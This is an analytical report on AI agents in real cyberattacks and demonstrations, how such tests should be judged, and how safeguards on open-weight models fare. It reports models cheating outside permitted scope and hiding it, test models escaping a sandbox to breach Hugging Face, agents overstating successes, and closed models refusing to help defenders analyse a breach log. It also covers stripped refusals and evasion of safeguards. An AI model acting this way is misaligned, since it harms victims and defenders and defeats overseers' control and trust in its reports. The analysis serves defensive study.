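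Working by hand, the same attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other servers. Unit 42 counted more than 460 attempted targets across the manual and automated work, not including an unknown number listed in a file the attacker had deleted.

Unit 42 says the agent failed only narrowly, because it would have compromised servers with weaker settings. That is rather generous. The agent chose its second product because the flaw was severe and the exploit was popular, and noticed only later that the exploit needed servers that allowed access without a login. An experienced attacker would probably have checked this first. Unit 42 also says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes, which seems exaggerated for a survey of ten product families and version checks on about 40 servers.

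The agent kept going without help, dropped a hopeless target and looked for a better one. But every request went to DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have refused it, so this was not a local agent. The attacker also tried Western tools. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

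### Four days in Taiwan's government systems

In August 2026, the Israeli company Dream published an analysis of an attack on an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. According to the CNN report *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (Egypt Independent, 2026), AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took 2,500 personnel records over four days in July. Dream worked from an archive of nearly 1,400 files that the operation had produced.

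Up to eight agents worked at once, choosing which systems to examine and looking up other techniques when one failed. The techniques were familiar, and *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), by the security vendor Tenable, attributes the break-ins to weak passwords and to server flaws that standard testing would have found. The agents also reviewed some of the government's published code for flaws, but nothing they found led to a confirmed exploit.

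How far the attack spread is less clear. SecurityBrief Asia writes that it moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. But the passage from Dream's post quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* describes the agents only as scanning those organisations for weaknesses.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that attackers had used AI agents, but said the operation also involved conventional hacking. Punto Informatico's *Agenti AI cinesi attaccano agenzie governative di Taiwan* reports that the ministry dated the start of the attacks to 20 July and saw no serious damage. Dream's archive covers 1 to 4 July, so the ministry may have been describing a wider series of attacks, and its statement doesn't necessarily confirm Dream's figures. Dream calls the attack "near-autonomous" and notes that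 building a system like this takes much more work than running a model. People chose the targets and set the goals.

The model that made the decisions is unknown. The attackers built their system on Hermes and OpenClaw, two open-source harnesses that can work with open-weight or closed models. CyberScoop wrote that the hackers used open-source models, and TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* called the attack "fully open source". However, the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT (2026) points out that Dream recovered only the structure around the model, not its identity. Tenable lists DeepSeek among the tools behind several similar campaigns, but specifically connects it only with Unit 42's attacker. Dream reports that the attackers had to get around safety guardrails, so the model had probably kept at least some of its refusals, which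 rules out few candidates. The case is good evidence of what agents can do against a real government, but it is not yet evidence about open-weight models.

The attribution is also uncertain. The operators wrote in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, which suggests they speak Chinese but doesn't identify their employer. Dream has not linked the attack to a state or a named group. Tenable notes that no second company has corroborated a link to a Chinese state body. It thinks the attacker was most likely a contractor close to the state or a patriotic hacker, with the state itself slightly less likely. It also considered whether someone had planted the clues.

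### More than 100 companies at about $50 each

In October 2026, Reuters reported on a much more productive attacker. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had found about two dozen exposed control panels for an open-source platform that coordinates agents, and could watch several hackers' agents at work. The busiest hacker, a Chinese speaker, began on 25 September. By mid-October, this hacker's agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops, and had succeeded with more than 100 (Reuters, in NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*).

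The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long and outlined the preferred tactics. The agents did nearly everything else. In one case, they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they moved on to a less prominent system connected to it. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands there. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, was impressed by some of the agents' techniques and said that solutions like this one are not straightforward. The Ritz Herald's *One Hacker, $5,000, More Than 100 Breaches* points out that the flaws were of old and well-documented kinds.

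Reuters describes the AI as a mixture of DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code is a harness, while DeepSeek makes models. A label in the attacker's records names both Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), a Russian news report. Fagerland infers that the cheap DeepSeek model was running inside Anthropic's software. If so, the campaign may not have used a Claude model. The inference is plausible, but NorForge has not confirmed it.

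The price of $50 comes from dividing an estimated $5,000 in token costs by 100 break-ins. NorForge's figures for individual tasks give the same result:

cost per break-in = cost per attempt ÷ success rate = $5 ÷ 0.10 = $50

The $5 includes failed and abandoned attempts, but not the hacker's time, the rented servers or the work of setting up the system. It is close to the $2 to $3 that a DeepSeek model cost per attempt in the Vals experiment on simulated networks.

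A break-in here meant running commands on a website's server and leaving a way back in, perhaps to reach payment systems later. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any. Deere, the farm equipment maker, said it had dealt with the incident and had no indication that anyone accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the attack hit a separate product-support site. Two smaller businesses confirmed break-ins, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating a report about a supplier's website. The other victims did not reply, so the total of more than 100 seems to rest largely on the hacker's own records. Agents in laboratory tests sometimes report successes that never happened, so the true number may be somewhat lower.

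### What real targets add to the laboratory results

The agents got into about 8% of the websites they tried, a lower rate than the weakest model achieved in the test by Luo and colleagues. But every server in that test had an exploitable flaw, so its success rates measure how well a model exploits one, while many of the real websites may have had none. The success rate in a real campaign also depends on how many sites are vulnerable, so it can't be used to rank models.

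Successful break-ins took the agents just under 23 hours on average, whereas Luo and colleagues stopped each attempt after 40 minutes. Some of the 23 hours may have been waiting time, but most of these break-ins would probably have counted as failures in a laboratory test with a short time limit.

The campaign also shows why a low success rate is good enough for some criminals. This hacker apparently didn't need to break into any particular shop, and at $5 per attempt could afford to fail on nine out of ten. By contrast, the attacker in Unit 42's report spent days targeting one Malaysian government body by hand. Being hard to break into is a good defence against an attacker who will take any victim, because the agents will succeed on other sites instead, but an attacker determined to get into one particular company will keep trying.

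### Where the models ran

Other reports from 2026 suggest that attackers use whatever tool is convenient, including closed models whose providers can monitor their use. Amazon reported that an attacker with few technical skills used DeepSeek and Claude against more than 600 company firewalls in 55 countries, according to Frank on Fraud's *Hacker With No Skills Used AI To Break Into 600 Companies* (2026). Claims Journal (2026) reports that Russian-speaking criminals broke into at least seven firms with help from the commercial coding assistant Cursor. TechRadar describes a beginner who breached 14 companies with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Only the agent software was on the rented server in that case, and the models were closed, although the researchers call the agents "local to the host". OpenAI's closed models also carried out the July breach of Hugging Face during internal testing, according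 to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

| Incident | Model | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's attacker | DeepSeek | its developer's service |
| Taiwan's government | not identified | unknown |
| More than 100 company websites | probably DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | unconfirmed, probably a paid service |
| More than 600 firewalls | DeepSeek and Claude | Claude on a provider's service, DeepSeek unknown |
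| Seven firms | Cursor's assistant | commercial service |
| 14 companies | Claude and Codex | their developers' services |

Some attackers therefore care less about privacy than the argument for local models assumes. They also have little financial reason to switch to a local model. At $5 per attempt, the $2,500 price of a top gaming card would pay for about 500 attempts and, at a 10% success rate, about 50 break-ins. Attackers can also run more attempts at once with a hosted model. The 100 successful break-ins would have taken a single agent about 96 days, not counting failed attempts, but the campaign took three weeks. A home computer would make more sense for someone who already owns the card, has a few targets in mind and particularly fears being reported.

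Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open-weight models are giving attackers more options outside monitored services, and that hackers are mostly adding AI to their existing methods rather than automating whole attacks from scratch. A criminal could easily use a small local model this way, to write a script or sort stolen files, without any outsider knowing.

### The attacks that nobody sees

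Most of the detailed evidence exists because attackers left their records where others could reach them. In Unit 42's case, the attacker's agent published its own files, and NorForge found control panels open to the internet. In the case of the 14 companies, the owner of the rented server noticed the activity and gave the files to researchers. These cases overrepresent careless attackers who work on servers. An agent on a private PC would keep its logs there, and its victims might see only what looked like an ordinary attack. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that no such attack has happened.

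The surviving records are also incomplete. The reported figures for Taiwan count only successes. They include 85 compromised accounts but not how many accounts the agents tried, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Unit 42's session log shows a string of failures, but it ends partway through the search. Human work is also easy to underestimate. The hacker's instruction was under 100 characters, but someone also had to connect the model to the harness, run 14 control panels and set up more than 1,100 attack projects.

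## How to judge a demonstration

Three informal demonstrations in 2026 appeared to show open-weight models hacking by themselves. Only one ran on a gaming card, and that agent did not reach its goal. In the other two, agents got into real computers and accounts, but the models ran on data-centre hardware. People who run their own experiment can record everything, unlike investigators of a real attack, who depend on the records the attacker left behind. Readers can therefore expect experimenters to state what ran where, how much help the agent had, how often it failed and who checked the result.

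### A home network, a person's accounts and a practice website

A Wired journalist examined a home network with an agent running a version of GLM-5.3 altered to no longer refuse such tasks. The agent found about a dozen devices, including a printer that anyone on the network could log into and gadgets with outdated software. It reported that a Linux PC seemed fairly secure, and its password guesses there failed. Then it found a login key on the journalist's computer, used it to log into the PC and started looking for a way to gain full control.

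The agent worked from the journalist's computer, which the PC already trusted, so the episode is a fair example of lateral movement. An outsider would first have had to break into that computer. The model also ran remotely. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the company behind this altered model sells access to it on its own servers and does not offer the weights for download.

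In a five-hour test by newsletter writer Shrivu Shankar, about 100 agents tried to break into Shankar's own online accounts, starting with little more than a name. They compromised five accounts, three through flaws in Shankar's old side projects and two by guessing passwords. They found no new flaws in outside services and did not get into Shankar's email, password manager or bank. Shankar controlled the models, which were altered versions of GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but ran them for about $210 on rented data-centre cards rather than consumer hardware.

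The third demonstration did use consumer hardware. Aitherium's *15 Minutes of Autonomous Red Team*, a software vendor's account of its own product, describes an 8-billion-parameter model quantized to 4 bits and run on one 32 GB gaming card. In 15 minutes, the agent sent more than 30 requests to a practice website, found six addresses on it and tried four kinds of attack, but did not capture the flag. When its first attempts failed, it mostly tried small variations on them.

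### Nine questions

| Question | Home network | Shankar's accounts | Practice website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model, at what precision, on which machine? | GLM-5.3, precision not given, provider's servers | three named models, rented data-centre cards | 8 billion parameters, 4 bits, one gaming card |
| What information and tools did the agent have? | a trusted computer inside the network | a name, a browser and rented servers | the site's address and a purpose-built harness |
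| Where did people step in? | chose the targets, stopped one attack | monitored the runs, changed some goals | repaired the harness after a first attempt |
| Was the flaw planted, known or new? | ordinary misconfigurations | unknown flaws in small private projects, weak passwords | planted |
| How many attempts, and which ones count? | no count | about 100 agents with differing goals | one full run described |
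| Who confirmed success? | the journalist, watching | Shankar, checking each claim | nobody needed to, as no flag was captured |
| Could the model have memorised the answer? | very unlikely | very unlikely | not discussed |
| Which defences were active? | those of an ordinary home | those of each website | not stated |
| How would a scanner, a frontier model and a person have done? | not tested | not tested | not tested |

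The two demonstrations on data-centre hardware have an advantage over many academic tests because nobody had prepared their targets for an AI agent or published solutions to them. But none of the three demonstrations included a comparison, so they can't show how much the language model contributed. An ordinary network scanner would probably have found the open printer and the outdated gadgets too.

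### What the agent was given

Some tests give an agent most of the answer. Luo and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for supplying the names and versions of a server's programs, the place to attack or even the route to follow. A reader can't tell from the success rate alone whether an agent had this help.

An agent can succeed because its reference library already contains a working exploit for the target. Peng and colleagues ran 13 attack frameworks and two general coding agents twice each against a web server with a published flaw. Eight of the 30 runs succeeded. Only one framework succeeded both times, and its developers had put a working exploit for that flaw into its library. It failed when the library was removed.

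Reference libraries can also make an agent worse. Peng and colleagues tested six frameworks with and without their libraries, and three scored clearly higher without the libraries, one rising from 42 to 57 points. The libraries had supplied material that did not match the target, which misled the agents. The study's two coding agents, which had only simple instructions, scored 72 and 69 points, more than most of the purpose-built frameworks. A demonstrator who credits a library or harness therefore needs to run the agent without it too. Aitherium attributes much of its agent's competence to the surrounding software but did not test the same model in a plain harness.

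A model can seem more skilled than another just because its harness keeps more of the session in context. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same practice system. A Qwen model reused a password from one service on another in 57% of its runs, and GPT-4o mini did so in 49%. The other two never did, but their harness kept only the last five exchanges, so the password may no longer have been in their context.

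Human help is harder to count, because much of it happens between runs. Aitherium describes its 15-minute run as free of human guidance, which seems true of the run itself. In the first attempt, however, the agent had no working web tools, and the developers had to fix three faults in the harness. Such repairs are normal in software development, but an account of the demonstration should include the failed attempt because it showed the developers what the next one needed.

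### Counting the attempts

A single failed run shows even less than a single successful one. If an agent fails in all of *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A single failure rules out only success rates above 95%. Ten failures in a row rule out rates above 26%, and 100 in a row rule out rates above 3%. Aitherium concludes from its run that the small model lacks creativity. Other experiments make that plausible, but this run adds almost no evidence for it.

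About 100 agents got into five of Shankar's accounts, which suggests a success rate of 5%, or a cost of $42 per account. Neither number would apply to another person. All the agents attacked the same set of accounts, some had the alternative goal of finding sensitive personal information, and most people have not built several old websites with flaws. Measuring a useful rate would require many volunteers, with the same number of agents assigned to each.

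Success rates from larger experiments can also obscure choices about which runs were counted. Air and colleagues used 22 versions of the instructions across more than 1,000 runs, so their success rates are averages over wordings that may have worked quite differently. The way they treat refusals is enough to change one model's rate from 19% to 7%.

Partial progress should be reported separately from full success, because it can look impressive even when the system never succeeds. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older penetration-testing system, which relied on a human operator, with an autonomous successor. The older system completed about half the subtasks on machines that it never took over. Aitherium's six addresses and four kinds of attack are also partial progress, but they are even weaker evidence because they measure activity rather than steps towards the flag.

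Judging a demonstration requires knowing why runs failed, as well as how many. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* classified some failed runs as refusals, but the full logs showed that the connection to the model had broken down. Cut-off replies from the service ended 39 of the 100 Claude runs, whereas 52 of the Qwen runs ended because the agent stopped too early. In a success rate, both count as failures at hacking, although the first kind mostly reflects the connection.

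### Proof that does not come from the agent

Shankar's agents claimed to have found six software flaws. Shankar checked them and found that three were real, while the others had no real impact or were unconvincing. Someone reading only the agents' reports would have counted all six.

In one of the few other results from a consumer machine, the security consultancy SRLabs ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a Mac laptop and had it review the source code of a financial app and a voting app. The model reported about as many problems as GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did, including some that the larger models had missed. This is promising for companies that want to keep their code private. But similar numbers of reported problems can include very different numbers of real flaws, and finding a real flaw does not show that the model could use it to break in.

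Peng and colleagues show how much work proper checking can take. More than 15 researchers spent four months reading over 1,500 logs. One framework had reported a false flag on 9 of the 22 tasks. In another case, an agent had correctly combined two flaws, but treated a piece of its own test text as the flag and stopped. The harness caused some of the errors. It ended one run because the model had written a placeholder that looked like a flag, although the model had never reported finding one. Comparing each supposed flag with the real one would have caught all of these errors.

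A misled agent can also miss a real flaw. *ATOBench* tested this on a practice online shop with GPT-5.5 and one recent model each from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba. Software between the agent and the shop altered certain responses after the shop had processed the request, so the evidence the agent saw changed but the flaw did not. Each model made 15 pairs of runs on each of three flaws, with true responses in one run of each pair and some altered responses in the other. A finding counted only if the agent had obtained real evidence, reported the flaw and had a record that supported the report.

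| Flaw in the shop | What the altered responses did | Supported findings, true responses | Supported findings, altered responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database attack through login or search | hid the standard proof every time | 44% | 0% |
| One customer can see another's basket | disguised the first two views | 45% | 40% |
| Login data reveals password information | removed the information once | 84% | 59% |

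On the database flaw, the altered responses led agents to take more actions, a median of 14 more than in the paired run, and to repeat themselves much more. In 19 of the 75 runs, the agent tried a different approach, but it never recovered the proof. Doubling the time limit in 18 further pairs did not help. A long log of plausible attacks is therefore poor evidence that an agent is making progress.

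The three rows don't show that agents handle database flaws worst, because the deception there was permanent. In the other two rows it stopped after one or two responses, so an agent that tried again could see the truth. *ATOBench* measures missed flaws rather than invented ones, so its practical lesson is that an agent's failure to find a weakness doesn't prove a system is secure. The Wired journalist's agent called the Linux PC fairly secure shortly before getting in another way.

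An automatic check can confirm that an agent obtained the flag, but someone has to read the log to find out whether it broke the rules to get it. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in a series of UK government hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat, meaning that it acted outside the permitted scope to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, and the models often didn't admit it afterwards.

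### Open tests and private ones

It is hard for researchers to make a test both easy to check and safe from memorisation, because the published details that let others check it can also end up in a model's training data.

Happe and Cito's Cochise is a small, open research harness, and every model they test uses it. The agent runs on a separate computer from the network it attacks, so it can't alter its own logs. The published logs let other researchers study the attacks without setting up the test network, which needs 190 GB of storage. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 each took over all three parts of the network in three of five runs.

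Opus and Gemini each succeeded in three of five attempts, though that result is compatible with any success rate from about 23% to 88%. Opus was faster, compromising about 38 accounts per hour to Gemini's 16, but Gemini cost less, at $0.11 per account to Opus's $0.74. Someone reporting only one of these three measures could have presented either model as the better one. Happe and Cito did not test a local model. Their network is a public practice environment, so both models' training data may have included information about it.

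In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Noah Lebovic (2026) uses ten private scenarios built on unpublished vulnerabilities. A perfect score means that the model found and exploited the flaw by itself. DeepSeek V4 Flash did not reach a full exploit in any scenario, although it had gained full control in 99.2% of its runs in the privilege escalation test by Normann and colleagues. The tasks differ in more than secrecy, so memorisation may have little to do with the gap, but the results show that a near-perfect score on familiar flaws can be a poor predictor of performance on other tasks.

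Lebovic's main result is that two open-weight models can do better together than either does alone. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1 but approached the scenarios differently, and taking the better of their two results in each scenario brought the pair level with Claude Opus 4.7. Running both models doubles the number of tokens, which Lebovic considers fair because attackers are limited by money. A full set of runs cost $3.57 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $129.24 with Opus 4.7.

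The comparison lacks a control in which GLM-5.1 runs twice. Two attempts by the same model would also do better than one, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempt rather than the different approach. Readers also have to trust Lebovic's description of the scenarios, since publishing them would spoil the test.

### Ordinary tools and ordinary defences

Normann and colleagues come closest to answering all nine questions. They name the model, its precision and the graphics card, keep the test's details out of the training data, count every run and check each success with a fresh secret. They also compare their agent with other methods on the same 12 scenarios. ChainReactor, a conventional attack planner that doesn't use a language model, found a plan for one scenario when given 30 minutes for each. The human tester in earlier work solved nine, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every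 run. These comparisons show that the task is too varied for at least one good conventional tool but not especially hard for a frontier model.

Their test had no defenders, and neither did AISI's networks or most of the other tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the Toronto worm as better evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden.

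The password-reset emails in Shankar's experiment are slight evidence of what alarms would do. More than a dozen arrived while the agents were working, and an ordinary account holder might well have reacted to them. The agents also tried 16 times to trick Shankar with messages, but these attempts can't be scored because Shankar knew they were coming. Some of the messages arrived after Shankar had switched off the graphics cards, because the agents had scheduled them in advance. A report on a live test should also state how the demonstrator made sure the test had ended.

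### The cases side by side

| Case | Model size | Machine | Target | Help | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probst and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion | local machine | planted flaw, agent has an account | hints, better harness | 8 of 12 scenarios, best of three | full control or its password |
| Normann and colleagues | 4 billion | one gaming card | same scenarios | special training | 112 of 120 runs | secret file |
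| García-Carrasco and colleagues | 4 to 35 billion | one 96 GB card | published flaws in programs | source code, description | 211 of 360 runs | crash of the old version only |
| SRLabs | 35 billion | laptop | two apps | source code, tailored harness | as many findings as larger models | number of findings |
| Aitherium | 8 billion | one gaming card | practice website | tailored harness | no flag | flag |
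| Luo and colleagues (Qwen3-32B) | 32 billion | server with eight data-centre cards | known flaw among other services | exploit library | 70 of 300 servers, best of three | live connection |
| Air and colleagues (Qwen3.6-27B) | 27 billion | one 80 GB card | easy planted flaw | second agent for copying | 16 of 48 runs, refusals excluded | copy answers |
| Guan and colleagues | not given | shared 80 GB cards | 33 vulnerable machines | knowledge, shared memory | 23 machines in a week | outside login |
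| Zhou and Freeman (GLM-5.2) | 744 billion | separate server | eight open devices | no password needed | all eight in 4 of 5 trials | not described |
| AISI (GLM-5.2) | about 750 billion | data-centre hardware | 32-step network | initial access | 11 steps on average | steps completed |
| UK AISI and CAISI (Kimi K3) | 2.8 trillion | data-centre hardware | same network | initial access | 1 of 10 runs | steps completed |
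| Irregular (GLM-5.2) | 750 billion | self-hosted, data-centre hardware | multi-stage scenarios | not described | none completed | scenario completed |
| Lebovic | two large models | probably hosted | ten unpublished flaws | better result of two models | level with Claude Opus 4.7 | working exploit |
| Wired journalist | about 750 billion | provider's servers | home network | trusted computer | one PC entered | journalist watched |
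| Shankar | up to about 750 billion | rented data-centre cards | one person's accounts | a name, general tools | five accounts | Shankar checked |
| Unit 42's attacker | not given | DeepSeek's service | real servers | public exploits | no break-ins by the agent | session log |
| Attack on Taiwan | unknown | unknown | 21 government systems | people set the goals | 85 accounts, attempts unknown | attackers' files |
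| Campaign against online shops | not given | probably a paid service | 1,200 real websites | outline of tactics | more than 100 websites | mostly the attacker's records |

The results can't be ranked against each other because they count different things. Normann and colleagues count single runs, Luo and colleagues count servers compromised at least once in three attempts, and Guan and colleagues count machines compromised at any time in a week. A model could move a long way up or down the table just by being scored under a different rule.

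Most of the successes exploited weaknesses that a careful owner could have removed, such as an old published flaw, a weak password or a carelessly stored login. Lebovic's test is the clearest exception. In most of the laboratory cases, every target had a flaw to find, which may not be true of most well-kept machines.

In the cases on consumer hardware, the agents already had an account, worked from source code, or failed to get in. All the attacks on several machines or real victims used larger hardware, a paid service, or an unknown model. Nobody has yet shown, with independent verification, a model running on one gaming graphics card breaking into a network from outside.

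### The missing experiment

The most informative next test would run the same small model on a gaming card and on a data-centre card, attacking the same simulated network each time. For now, judging what a home computer can do requires combining results from different models, harnesses and targets. *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) cites a survey in which only about a quarter of the papers on hacking agents tested local or small models.

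Three sets of runs with the same harness, information and time limit would be enough to separate the main causes of a local agent's weaker performance. The first would use a model of about 27 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits on a 32 GB card. The second would use the same model uncompressed on a data-centre card, and the third would use a large open-weight model. Comparing the first two sets would show how much performance is lost by running on a home machine, and comparing the second and third would show how much is lost by using a smaller model.

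The attack should take few enough steps, probably five to ten, for the small model to succeed sometimes. With AISI's 32 steps, it might fail every time on both cards, which would make it impossible to compare their rates of full success. The flaws should be unpublished, and some of the networks should have no usable flaw, so that the test also measures false reports of success. The baseline would be a conventional scanner that tries every matching published exploit. Silent alarms could record how far each agent got before a defender could have noticed it, without extra runs.

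Such a test is affordable. The number of independent runs needed in each set, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, is roughly:

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one takes about 40 runs per set. Even if each run took 7 to 36 hours, the estimate for AISI's much longer network, one gaming card would finish a set in 12 to 60 days. Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

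If the small model did equally well on both cards, results from 80 GB cards would largely apply to home computers, and every better small model would immediately raise the risk from home computers. If it did much worse on the gaming card, limited memory and speed would still be holding home attackers back, and cheaper cards or cards with more memory would matter as much as better models.

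## What can be done when no provider can refuse

Once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer monitor how people use it, ban an attacker or withdraw the model. Before release, they can train the model to refuse harmful requests, leave hacking material out of its training data, or delay publication. In 2026, none of these did much to limit open-weight models. Refusals seldom stopped a test, a model trained without hacking material still solved four in five exploit-building tasks, and the best-known delay lasted two weeks. Most of the protection therefore has to come from securing the systems that agents attack. Ordinary measures, such as installing updates promptly and using unique passwords, would have blocked many of the attacks in these experiments, whichever model was used.

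### Which safeguards survive a download

The provider of a closed model can log requests, close accounts, screen requests with a classifier (a separate program that looks for signs of misuse), and repair weak safeguards. AISI points out that these measures all depend on controlling access to the model, so a developer that publishes the weights gives them up permanently. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still screen its own customers, but anyone it turns away can run the same model elsewhere.

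A downloaded model still refuses some requests because the effects of refusal training are in its weights. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals, so they mostly restrain people who use the model as published. Filtering the training data is harder to undo because the model starts with less ability. Delaying a model's release gives defenders time to prepare but doesn't change the model.

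### How often the models refused

UK AISI's tests of open-weight models ran "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, usually one that involved working out how a program functions without its source code, but complied after a few repeated requests. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests, according to The Straits Times. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from doing offensive work.

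In Palisade's experiment, the largest open-weight model refused most runs against the first target, while the smaller Qwen models refused fewer than one in five. This suggests that someone using a model small enough for a gaming card would seldom get a refusal. It doesn't establish that larger models refuse more, since the largest model never refused on the second target.

CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, although its safeguards didn't stop it from helping to build exploits. CAISI also notes that this resistance matters little when people host the model themselves, because they can bypass the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

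Closed models don't reliably stop attackers either. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) discusses the beginner who breached 14 companies with closed models. In more than 1,000 sessions, OpenAI's model flagged one violation of its usage policy and Anthropic's flagged nine. The hacker had described the work as authorised testing, which a model cannot verify. Uren concludes that only the user's intent separates criminal hacking from legitimate security work, which often involves the same requests.

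A closed model's main advantage may therefore be that its provider can still act after a refusal has failed. OpenAI disabled an account it linked to Unit 42's attacker, but nobody could have cut off access to a model running on the attacker's own computer. Uren thinks the beginner could now do the same work with a locally hosted Qwen 3.6. That is plausible for parts of the job, but no published test shows it for a whole break-in.

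### Moonshot's filtered model

Moonshot noticed that its models became better at exploiting flaws with more post-training. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of two other open-weight models on the same test.

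| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But the unfiltered version had gained 57 percentage points on Kimi K3, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain.

Filtering would also add little work for an attacker. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the filtered model would succeed in about 43% of single attempts and the unfiltered one in 54%. The filtered model would then need four or five attempts to solve as many tasks as the unfiltered one solves in three. In reality, filtering may have made some tasks impossible for the model, however often it tries.

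Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. By its own figures it succeeded, and it also avoided setting a new high for open-weight models, since the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's. But attackers lost nothing, because they could already download DeepSeek's stronger model. The rule also loosens over time, since every more capable closed model raises the level Moonshot would consider acceptable to publish.

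Filtering still has an advantage over refusals, because it leaves no trained behaviour to switch off. Someone with the weights would have to restore the missing skill through further training, or supply the knowledge through the harness, as Guan and colleagues did for their worm. It is unclear how well filtering would work on a model that fits a gaming card. A small model has less general coding skill to compensate for what was filtered out, so it might lose more than Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Maier suggests that other developers publish the same with-and-without comparison, which would help answer this if they included their small models.

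### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. In August 2026, it announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners could use the model in the meantime, and that Z.ai offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for flaws. The company argued that an open world needs an "open shield", but acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after publication.

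The work on safeguards seems to have achieved little, given how GLM-5.3 behaved in the tests by Irregular and by Fasano and colleagues. The partners' two-week head start may have been more useful. A partner could scan its software in that time and perhaps write some fixes, but many users would not yet have installed them. Z.ai has credited its models with finding more than 2,400 flaws, but it published that number on the day it announced the delay, so the number can't be used to measure what the delay achieved.

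Anthropic gave defenders much longer with Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the permanent limits at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can restrict access this way only until it publishes them.

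### The breach that closed models refused to analyse

The strongest practical case for open-weight models in defence comes from the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with their safeguards switched off. The models escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers. They got in through a malicious dataset, collected login details for internal systems and used them to move between groups of servers.

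According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first used closed models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and used it to work out the timeline, list the logins the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. This analysis took hours instead of the usual days and sent neither the attack data nor the logins outside the company.

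Hugging Face recommends that, before an incident, defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves. It also says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The episode is also not evidence that open-weight models help attackers, since the attacking models were OpenAI's own.

Better access to closed models could have solved part of the problem. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* reports that Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's Trusted Access programme. A provider that has already verified an organisation has less reason to mistake its investigators for intruders. But the organisation would still have to send its attack data and logins to an outside company, and would have to register before it needed help.

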